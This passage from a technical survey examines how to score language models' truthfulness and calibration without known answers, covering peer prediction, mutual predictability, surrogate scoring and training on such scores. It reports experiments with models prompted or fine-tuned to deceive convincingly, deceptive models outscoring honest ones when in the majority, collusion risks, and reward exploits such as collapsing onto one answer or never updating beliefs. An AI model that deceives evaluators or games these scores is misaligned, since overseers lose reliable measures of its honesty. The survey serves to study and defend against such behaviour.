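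The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly all the methods' labels still did when it asked whether the statement was factually correct. The exceptions were methods that combined many directions from the model's internal activity.

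Answers to factual questions can be coherent but wrong, for example when statements are labelled "true" or "false" according to their political leaning. Once a model has seen a few left-wing statements labelled "true" and a few right-wing ones labelled "false", it can easily predict the remaining labels. A tester who had no fact-checks to compare the labels with would see no sign of a problem.

### Confidence when there is no answer

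In the third test, which concerns confidence directly, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims that have no factual answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. Each method gave every item a truth score. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and middling scores to the political claims.

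They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variance in truth scores that comes from differences among the maths scores. Maths and political items are weighted equally. If the maths scores are split evenly between +1 and −1 and the political scores are all 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the political scores are also split evenly between +1 and −1, it is 50%.

Every method without a full set of correct labels scored below 60% on relative confidence, even those that separated right solutions from wrong ones well. If the maths and political items have the same average score, 60% means that the political scores are still spread about 80% as widely as the maths scores. At least one method instead gave the two kinds of item different average scores, which also lowers relative confidence. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school maths with political opinions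 is artificial, but real research questions also include some that the model can answer and some that nobody can, and a user needs to know which are which.

There is no obvious reason to expect a method based on coherence to give political claims middling scores, because political opinions predict one another well. If the other labels follow a conservative pattern, the model can assign a high probability to the label "true" for the next conservative claim. That probability measures how well the label fits the others, so it can be high even when there is no fact for the label to match.

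Probabilities with low mutual predictability can still be useful, because they can show where the model's picture of a group is incomplete or contradictory. Mahbub and colleagues treated low predictability as a sign that the model was unsure what a group believed, and collected human answers to those questions. This improved later predictions more than collecting the same number of human answers to arbitrary questions.

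High predictability is less informative, particularly after a search such as ICM has chosen the labels for their mutual predictability. In the example of four claims all labelled "true", the model gave each label a probability of 0.95, but only half of the labels could be correct.

Mutual predictability also can't detect miscalibration if the answers are only labels. In the worked example, A, B, C and D all favour "no" for the first group of questions and "yes" for the second. Their labels are identical, so they get the same score, although A is perfectly calibrated and C is overconfident. If a judge had to predict the forecasters' stated probabilities instead, E would probably score best, because a judge that has seen 99 of E's forecasts, all 0.5, can easily guess the hundredth.

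## Peer prediction between different models

Peer prediction compares answers from different models. Economists first developed it for people, to encourage honest product reviews and survey answers when nobody could check them.

### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

The simplest scheme pays reviewers for agreeing with one another. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which this fails. Half of all products are good and half are poor. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones. A buyer who has had a bad experience should conclude that her product is probably poor, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If agreement earns her money, she will report a good experience that she didn't have.

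Their alternative uses her review to forecast the next one. A central system with these percentages forecasts a 54% chance of a good review if she reports a bad experience and a 71% chance if she reports a good one. Her payment depends on this forecast's log score against the next buyer's review. Given what she believes, the expected score is 0.69 if she is honest and 0.75 if she lies. Lower scores are better, so she expects to earn more by being honest.

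Honesty is a buyer's best strategy only if the next buyer is honest too. Everyone being honest is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but so is everyone giving a good review. Each buyer then scores 0.34, compared with an average of 0.63 under honesty, and lower scores are better. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites an experiment in which people reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

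The system also requires the probability of each kind of review for each kind of product. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes this requirement by asking people for both their own answers and their predictions of how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. If 30% of people give an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions was 20%, the score is ln 1.5 = 0.41.

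This favours answers that are surprisingly common over those that are just popular. In the example, a buyer who had a bad experience thinks 46% of other buyers did too, while a buyer who had a good experience thinks 29% of others had a bad one. The first buyer therefore expects bad experiences to be more common than buyers as a whole predict. If the others answer honestly, her best choice is to do the same, even though she expects to be in the minority.

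A presentation of *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses a puzzle to explain why predictions can reveal knowledge. The puzzle is to work out how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, although three seems obvious, and the people who set the question for an American university entrance exam in 1982 got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer can guess that many others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that another person will say four. A tester who can't solve the puzzle could therefore use the predictions to identify who understands it best. Participants could cheat, though, by predicting the others honestly and giving a random answer that nobody else can predict. The method for language models prevents this by having a third party make all the predictions.

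### The score between two models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen give each model one of three roles. The source is the model that earns the score, the target is another model that answers the same question, and the expert estimates probabilities. The source earns

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

so its score is positive if its answer made the target's answer less surprising to the expert. Here, higher is better. Every participant takes a turn as the source for every other participant, and its final score combines the results from all targets and experts.

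The expert first sees three earlier questions with the answers of both models, called Alice and Bob. It then sees a new question with Alice's answer, and the experimenters record the probability it gives to Bob's exact answer. They repeat this without Alice's answers and take the difference. The answers include the models' reasoning, which makes up most of the text and therefore most of the score.

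Suppose two models each answer balanced yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. They agree if both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), which adds up to 68%. An expert that knows this gives the target's answer a probability of 0.68 if it matches the source's and 0.32 if it doesn't, compared with 0.5 before seeing the source's answer. The source's average score is

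0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) = 0.066.

Scores are in nats because the logarithms are natural. A source that always answers "yes" scores 0, because its answer gives the expert no information. A source that is always right scores 0.193 with the same target, so becoming more accurate raises a source's score if the errors are independent.

Shared errors also raise the source's score. If the two models always give the same answer, the expert can predict the target's answer with certainty and the source scores ln 2 = 0.693, although both models are still wrong 20% of the time. Partial overlap raises the score by a smaller amount. If each model is wrong on half of the questions that the other gets wrong, they agree 80% of the time and the source scores 0.193, the same as the source that is always right.

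Language models share many errors. In the Polymarket test described earlier, the average correlation between models' squared errors was 0.62. If the mistakes of two models that are each right 80% of the time were this strongly correlated, each model would score 0.32, about five times as much as if their errors were independent. A high score can therefore come from accuracy or from shared errors.

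### What the incentive theorem requires

Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that it is an equilibrium for all participants to answer honestly and all experts to report honest probabilities, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related.

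The proof relies on mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If everyone is honest, a source's expected score for each target is the mutual information between their two answers. A dishonest source reports some function of its private answer, such as "no" whenever it believes "yes". By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to one quantity can't increase its mutual information with another, so dishonesty can't raise the source's expected score.

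Honesty here means only that a model reports what it believes. Two models that believe the same falsehood and report it satisfy the theorem and score well. The theorem also doesn't rule out collusion, in which several models agree on a dishonest strategy. It applies to models that have adapted to the score, for example by training on it, but the models in the evaluation experiments had not done so.

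The common prior is unrealistic, as Qiu, Carroll and Allen acknowledge, so they prove a second theorem for agents whose priors are random draws from one population. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can expect to gain more than ε by deviating if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + K/δ).

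I limits how much one answer can change the log probability of another, L limits how far two priors can differ in log probability, and K is the number of possible answers. If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the bound requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts for multiple-choice questions with four options. For free text of fewer than 1,024 characters, an example from the paper, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The experiments used a handful of models. The method may work with far fewer participants and experts than the bound requires, but only experiments can show whether it does.

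A large population is also meant to encourage models to report private information. If a model knows something that no other participant or expert knows, reporting it won't help anyone predict the other answers, so the model has no reason to share it. But in a large and varied group, a model can rarely be sure that it is the only one to know something. The presentation describes both this and the use of large groups to prevent collusion as heuristics rather than robust solutions.

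### Tests with small experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen collected 37,079 questions with known answers in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They used the answers only to check the results. In one test, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions in free text, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B as the expert. The larger models tended to get higher scores.

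The experimenters then averaged each model's score and accuracy within each domain. The two averages had an overall correlation of 0.50, but the correlation varied greatly between domains.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Some of the overall correlation may be because certain domains are easier for every model. But the gap in score between two models also tended to follow the gap in their accuracy, which differences in domain difficulty would not explain. The method worked best in subjects where answers are easiest to check. It gave almost no information about accuracy in the humanities, where a score without outcomes would be most useful. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest that models' priors differ less in science and mathematics.

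The results for single answers depend heavily on the size of the expert. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for peer prediction and for a judge model that rated each answer. The participants had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
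| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction did better with the three smallest models, and the judge did better with those of 1 billion parameters or more. The best result came from the largest judge. With the two largest experts, peer prediction gave wrong answers slightly higher scores than right ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the method then needs some known outcomes, and an expert that works on those questions may not work on harder ones.

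The paper attributes the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. That can't be the whole explanation, since a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of 0.80 with the label.

The evidence is stronger for detecting deliberate deception. In these experiments, copies of one model answered the same questions, some prompted to be honest and others prompted to give false but convincing answers. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and the paper reports that it generally improved as the gap widened. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback, without any prompt to deceive.

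Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so a witness makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and lies do more harm.

Individual pairings don't always fit this explanation. With copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it had 7 billion. The trend may also not extend to today's best models, which are far stronger than any of these.

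The score can favour deceptive models when honest models are not in the majority. With four participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. When false answers follow a common pattern, an expert can use one to help predict another, just as it can with shared errors.

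### Other ways to measure shared information

Experts need to report token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead show an overseer model two responses and ask whether they concern the same source, such as the same document. Half of the pairs share a source, and the rest are random combinations. The score adds the overseer's accuracy on same-source pairs to its accuracy on random pairs, then subtracts 1. For the two models that are right 80% of the time, an overseer that guesses "same question" whenever the answers agree is right on 68% of same-source pairs and 50% of random ones, so the score is 0.18.

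Robertson and Koyejo tested the method in ten domains, with responses that either conveyed the source faithfully or distorted it. When they also altered responses to fool the evaluation, the method had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77. The AUC is the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair containing a distorted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models that judged quality directly had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67. Robertson and Koyejo warn that responses can also score higher because they share unhelpful material. For example, two models could both add the same irrelevant sentence to every summary of a given document.

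Their score is based on total variation distance, which can't exceed 1, whereas Shannon's mutual information, used above, has no upper limit. The difference matters when the overseer has few samples and knows nothing about how responses are distributed. Robertson and Koyejo prove that in the worst case, each additional nat of Shannon information the overseer wants to guarantee requires about 1.65 times as many pairs, a problem total variation doesn't have.

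Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, ask how many pairs of answers are needed for a score that is correct on average. No fixed number is enough for Shannon information. For yes-or-no answers, three pairs or fewer don't allow any useful measure of information, and four or five allow exactly one, determinant mutual information. It is proportional to

(P(yes, yes) × P(no, no) − P(yes, no) × P(no, yes))²,

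where each pair lists the first model's answer and then the second's. With six pairs, other measures become possible. If the number of pairs may vary, a measure based on the quadratic scoring rule needs fewer than three on average.

A score that is correct on average can still be very noisy. In the example, even if the expert's probabilities are exactly right, a tester would need about 220 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the average score of 0.066 is above zero.

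*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the second model with repeated runs of the first. The tester takes one answer and counts how many runs it takes to get that answer again, first on the same question (s) and then on randomly chosen questions (n). The score is H(n − 1) − H(s − 1), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. On average, this equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability on this question to its probability across all questions. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time on this question and 50% of the time overall, a "yes" scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 on average.

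For yes-or-no answers, this takes at most five runs on average. But it measures how much the answer depends on the question, not whether the answer is true. A model that makes the same mistake in every run scores as well as one that is always right.

### Why these scores miss miscalibration

Scores of this kind can't detect miscalibration because they don't depend on what the answers are called. Let R be the source's report and T the target's answer. Suppose the source replaces every report r with a new label f(r), and different reports always get different labels. Anyone who knows the labels can work out r from f(r), so

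P(T, given f(r)) = P(T, given r).

The other term in the score, ln P(T), doesn't involve the source, so the source's score on every question is unchanged. The same is true of total variation and determinant mutual information, because relabelling one model's answers only rearranges the table of joint probabilities.

In the worked example, the final reports of A, B, C and D are all relabellings of one another. Where A and D say 0.3, B says 0.2 and C says 0.1, and the same goes for 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. All four must therefore get the same score, whoever the target is. Even if the target's answers were the actual outcomes, each would earn

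0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082,

and E would earn 0. A forecaster who gave the first group 70% and the second group 30%, and so favoured the wrong side every time, would also earn 0.082. Like the heavy-snow forecasts described earlier, these are useful to anyone who knows the code. The score therefore measures something close to resolution and ignores calibration.

This assumes that the expert has learned the code. Robertson gives an example in which two models always reach the right answer, but one starts reporting the opposite. A score with a fixed rule that rewards agreement falls from 1.25 to 0.75, while a score whose rule adapts to the new reports stays at 1.25. A language model acting as the expert falls between these two cases, because it has seen a few earlier answers but also has prior assumptions. It may therefore give A and C different scores, but the difference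 reflects how it interprets their numbers, not how often the events happened.

A score that uses only the forecasts cannot rank A above C without assuming something about how the forecasts relate to the outcomes. If the events in the two groups had happened 10% and 90% of the time, C would be calibrated and A would not, yet every forecast would be the same.

### Scoring probabilities against other forecasts

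Some methods make such an assumption by treating other people's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes reciprocal scoring for questions that never settle. Two separate teams answer the same questions, and each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median. Forecasts closer to that median score better. The method compares the numbers themselves, so relabelling them changes the result.

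The next table applies it to the worked example, using the squared distance from the other team's median. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | Median 0.3 / 0.7 | Median 0.2 / 0.8 | Median 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

If the median is calibrated and separates the two groups, as in the first column, each forecaster's score is its Brier score minus A's Brier score of 0.21. The method then detects C's overconfidence without using any outcomes. If the median is as overconfident as C, C gets a perfect score, because reciprocal scoring measures calibration only relative to the other team.

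Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices a few weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and gave a third group prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40) and both clearly beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group. The panel was more accurate than any of the groups, so the experiment shows that rewarding people for matching an accurate panel works, but it did not test what happens when the panel is biased.

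Reciprocal scoring can go wrong in several ways. Forecasters who expect the other team to be too optimistic do best to copy that optimism, and those with private information may do best to ignore it. Forecasters may also all settle on an easy answer such as zero, or collude with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues propose choosing forecasters with strong records and using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also used the method to compare policies against COVID-19, where nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes it for long-range forecasts of threats to humanity.

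*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes proxy scoring rules, which replace the outcome in an ordinary scoring rule with an estimated probability. If the estimate is correct on average and its errors are unrelated to the forecast, the expected score is (q − p)² plus the variance of those errors, where q is the forecast and p is the true probability. The variance is the same for every forecaster, so forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score.

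The method depends on the estimate being unbiased. One recommended estimate is the average forecast, moved further from 50% because averages are often too cautious. For the five forecasters, the average final forecasts are 28% and 72%, which are already slightly too extreme. Moving them to 20% and 80% would make B look better than A, as in the table's middle column.

Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu and Chen introduced, allow the stand-in to be wrong if the tester knows how often. Let z be another forecaster's yes-or-no answer, a the chance that z is "no" when the truth is yes, and b the chance that z is "yes" when the truth is no. If S₁ and S₀ are a forecast's Brier scores for a yes and a no, the surrogate score is

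((1 − b)S₁ − aS₀) / (1 − a − b) if z is "yes", and

((1 − a)S₀ − bS₁) / (1 − a − b) if z is "no".

Suppose a and b are both 0.2 and the forecast is 70%, so that S₁ is 0.09 and S₀ is 0.49. The surrogate score is −0.043 if z is "yes" and 0.623 if z is "no". If the event happens, z is "yes" 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which is S₁. The same calculation gives S₀ if the event doesn't happen. The surrogate score therefore equals the true Brier score on average, including any penalty for miscalibration. It is noisier than the true score, and the noise grows as a + b approaches 1 and the answers become uninformative.

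The tester can estimate a and b from how often one forecaster says "yes" and how often two or three say it together. The tester must also know, from a source other than the forecasts, whether more than half of the true answers are yes. Otherwise, the tester couldn't tell accurate forecasters on one set of questions from forecasters who always report the opposite on a set with yes and no reversed. The procedure fails if exactly half the true answers are yes, as in the worked example, but Liu and Chen suggest adding or removing questions to change the balance.

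The more serious assumption is that forecasters make their errors independently, given the true answer. Suppose all the other forecasters answer "no" to the first group of questions and "yes" to the second. They are wrong 30% of the time, but because they always agree, the procedure estimates their error rate as zero. It then scores everyone as if their shared answers were correct. A gets 0.09, B gets 0.04 and C gets 0.01, so C, the most overconfident forecaster, ranks first.

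Liu and Chen tested the method on people's answers to questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The surrogate scores were close to the true Brier scores in all seven datasets, and also for over 1,000 people who forecast geopolitical events. But the procedure underestimated some error rates. On general knowledge, people were wrong 49% of the time when the answer was yes and 45% when it was no, while the estimates were 35% and 31%. Shared misconceptions would cause such underestimates, and language models trained on much the same text probably have many of them in common.

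## Training models on these scores

Developers can also train a model using a score as the reward, but the score may then stop tracking quality. Among existing models, a score may track quality just because more capable models tend to score higher. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, including tricks that were rare before. For example, mutual predictability can be a useful measure of existing models because few of them label every claim "true". A model trained to maximise it could learn to give every claim that label, unless another part of the reward prevents this.

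Most of the experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on which answers it already produces and how the reward ranks them.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that two reward schemes with the same average reward at the start of training can lead to opposite behaviour. A model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm this. If it answers "correct", the program can only run tests, so the model earns the reward whenever the tests miss a bug. The model got better at finding real counterexamples when the reward required a checker to confirm each one,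 but its counterexamples never improved when a lottery decided the reward.

### Training on outcomes

Proper scoring rules are the safest rewards in theory, because no report has a better expected score than the true probability. But training stops long before a model reports true probabilities, and different rules move its reports toward them in different ways.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scoring rules. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, each with summaries of articles published before the forecast date, and tested the trained models on 965 other questions. The rules were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two from the beta family, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalised most. Beta(2,8) gives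 more weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%.

In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, so it doesn't depend on calibration.

| Reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
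| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved accuracy. The trained models differ much more in calibration than in accuracy. The worst Brier score is only 5% higher than the best, while the worst calibration error is more than twice the best.

Calibration under Beta(8,8) was probably poor because the rule barely penalises errors on unlikely events. Under a proper rule, the expected penalty for a small error is proportional to the square of the error times a weight that depends on the true probability p. For the Brier score, this weight is constant. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the penalty for an error at 10% is 2.8 times that for an equal error at 50%. For Beta(8,8) it is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)⁷, so the penalty at 10% is less than a thousandth of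 that at 50%. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many of the forecasts should have been low.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated that, for both the log and the Brier reward, about 60% of the improvement came from correcting forecasts that were too high or too low on average. So the models probably improved partly by learning that questions of this kind usually resolve to no. That would help less on a set like FABench's, where most questions resolved to yes.

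Each model in the main comparison was trained only once, so some of the differences may be luck. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward, the log-reward models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the same average AUC. Their average calibration error was also lower, 0.043 against 0.066, but the ranges overlapped. The log reward probably produces better calibration, though three runs each are too few to be sure. Two of the three log-reward models had calibration errors of 0.031 and 0.034. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average error of about 0.03 on this many questions if its forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins, so those two models had little detectable miscalibration.

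The two rewards also produced different kinds of error. The Brier-trained models used the information in the articles better, while the log-trained models gave less noisy forecasts. The Brier reward may therefore be better for someone who can average several forecasts, and the log reward for someone who acts on a single one.

Outcomes are a noisy reward even under a proper scoring rule. If a fair die lands on six, the training step favours the highest forecast for a six, although the right answer was one in six. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise slows learning. He took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the percentage chance of a yes. He then drew a yes or no at random with that probability and used the result to reward a small model. In one run the model learned nearly as well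 as with the true answers, but in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

Levy then trained on current market prices instead of outcomes, using 512 Polymarket questions. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, and they allow training on questions that are still open. The trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave probabilities closer to market prices than those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model of the time. But this comparison measures agreement with the market, so it doesn't show that the small model forecasts events better. A model trained this way also learns the market's errors.

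A training reward also needs a rule for missing forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gave an unreadable answer the worst possible Brier score, 1, during training, but only 0.25 in the evaluation. If training had used 0.25 as well, a model could have gained by not answering hard questions where its expected score was worse than that.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared reinforcement learning on the Brier score with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning improved calibration and resolution on forecasting questions. Supervised fine-tuning improved resolution less and made calibration worse, although its forecasts still became more accurate overall.

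The study's explanation is that the Brier score is strictly proper. This can't be the whole reason, because the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning is a log score, which is also strictly proper. The difference is probably that the usual loss applies to the text of the answer. If the training answer is "0.7", the loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to that exact text. The loss is the same whether the model's second choice was 0.6 or 0.1, although 0.6 would be a much better forecast.

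Supervised training can avoid this problem. *ConfTuner* (2025) has the model choose a confidence from 0 to N and uses the loss

Σ qᵢ(y − i/N)²,

where qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to choosing i, and y is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is the average Brier score of the confidences that the model might state, so a near miss costs less than a wild one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically improve calibration either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary pretraining tends to calibrate how often a model gives each answer, and predicts that reinforcement learning can undo this calibration. The argument depends on pretraining's log loss, and a reward for correct answers is not a log loss. The prediction is compatible with the good results above, where the reward scored the stated probability.

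### Training on peer prediction

Peer prediction needs no outcomes, so developers could use it to train models on questions that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen first fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers, lowering its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The answers came from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them prompted to deceive, and the expert model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters.

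This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the experimenters also built the pairs from a judge model's ratings, using either the same 135-million-parameter model or Mistral 7B as the judge. Peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better than either judge, even though the expert was far too weak to answer most of the questions itself.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen conclude that the method is robust to optimisation pressure, but their experiment tested this only mildly. They scored a fixed set of answers before training, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert. Three of the four copies were also honest, and the method can reward deception when honest models are not in the majority. The trained models did score higher with a different expert too, so they had not just learned the quirks of one. On an ordinary Llama model that had not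 learned to deceive, the training had little effect. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can restore honesty, but not that it can make an honest model more accurate.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, gave a model more freedom to exploit the score. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinion, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters using Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which rewards surprisingly common answers. The model was given a true-or-false question along with a user's view and answered 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward came entirely from these 64 responses.

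After training, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed a view fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The results were about as good as those from reinforcement learning on the correct answers. They come from one training run and 100 test questions, but chance in the choice of questions is not a plausible explanation for changes this large.

Two other runs collapsed onto a single answer because the reward can favour an answer for being more common than predicted, whether or not it is correct. Suppose 90% of the responses say "true", but all of them predicted that 70% would. The part of the reward that depends on the answer is then ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 for "true" and ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 for "false", so training makes "true" even more common. If every response comes to say "true" and predict that all the others will too, the reward is zero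 for all of them. The model then has nothing left to learn from and keeps giving the same answer. One of the two runs had left out the part of the reward that scores the predictions, which normally keeps them accurate as the answers change.

A collapsed model also has a perfect sycophancy score, since a model that always says "true" never changes its answer. Mytsyk and colleagues could recognise the collapse because accuracy fell to about 50%, but measuring accuracy requires the correct answers.

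Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four versions of peer prediction, and the theory was a poor guide to which would work. Honesty is an equilibrium in all four, but that doesn't guarantee that training will lead a dishonest group to honesty. The original truth serum and a simpler scheme that asks for no predictions both reduced sycophancy, and both give rarer answers higher scores. Two versions designed for small groups didn't help, including one in which no other equilibrium scores higher than honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the higher scores for rare answers matter most, but they call this a conjecture because they used only one dataset.

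Peer prediction can also improve answers without changing a model's weights. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have one model generate answers while several different models judge them. The judges earn rewards based on determinant mutual information and adjust their policies over repeated rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that these policies converge to a truthful equilibrium and report significant gains in factual accuracy on several benchmarks. As with similar scores, judges that consistently swap "true" and "false" earn the same reward as honest ones.

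### Training on belief updates

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on the martingale score. He et al. suggest it as future work and propose checking whether the Brier score improves along with M. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* says its framework can also train models on the signals it uses for evaluation, but the rewards it names are the Brier score and reasoning coverage (described below).

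M would be a risky reward on its own because a model can get a perfect score by ignoring all arguments and evidence. If the model never changes its estimates, every change in the numerator of M is zero, and so is M. Random changes unrelated to the first estimates also give zero on average.

In the worked example, a reward for bringing M closer to zero would not change C, because its M is already zero. It would move B in the right direction, since B's first estimates were better than its final ones. But D could raise its M from −0.5 to zero by keeping its first estimates of 0.1 and 0.9, which would worsen its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. D could also reach zero by starting at 0.3 and 0.7, which would be an improvement, but the reward would be the same either way.

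Rewarding the lowest possible M, including negative values, would be worse. A model could get an M of −1 by ending at 50% on every question, whatever probabilities it started with.

M is also a single value for a whole set of questions, while reinforcement learning requires a reward for each answer. If M is positive, the simplest way to lower its square is to reward the model for reducing its above-average estimates and raising its below-average ones. The model would then be rewarded for these changes whether or not the evidence on a particular question justified them. Since a judge model infers the beliefs from the written reasoning, the model could also learn to write reasoning so vague that the judge's estimate doesn't change.

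A Brier reward on the final estimate would remove most of these problems, but it requires known outcomes, and M is most useful where there are none. The test that He and colleagues propose would be informative if it also measured how far beliefs moved, because that would make it easy to spot a model that had stopped updating.

*From Drift to Coherence* describes the closest existing experiment, which aimed to stop a model's probabilities from drifting when it answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so that their probabilities for the next answer matched those for answers a few places later. This greatly reduced the drift and barely changed accuracy.

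The training had a mixed effect on calibration. In six comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model, each with the number of sample answers in the prompt held fixed, training lowered the calibration error in four and raised it in two. The error fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on one set of questions and rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on another. The paper concludes that coherence alone doesn't guarantee calibration, and that the method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. The method also involves no new evidence, so the experiment can't show how training on M would change a model's response to news.

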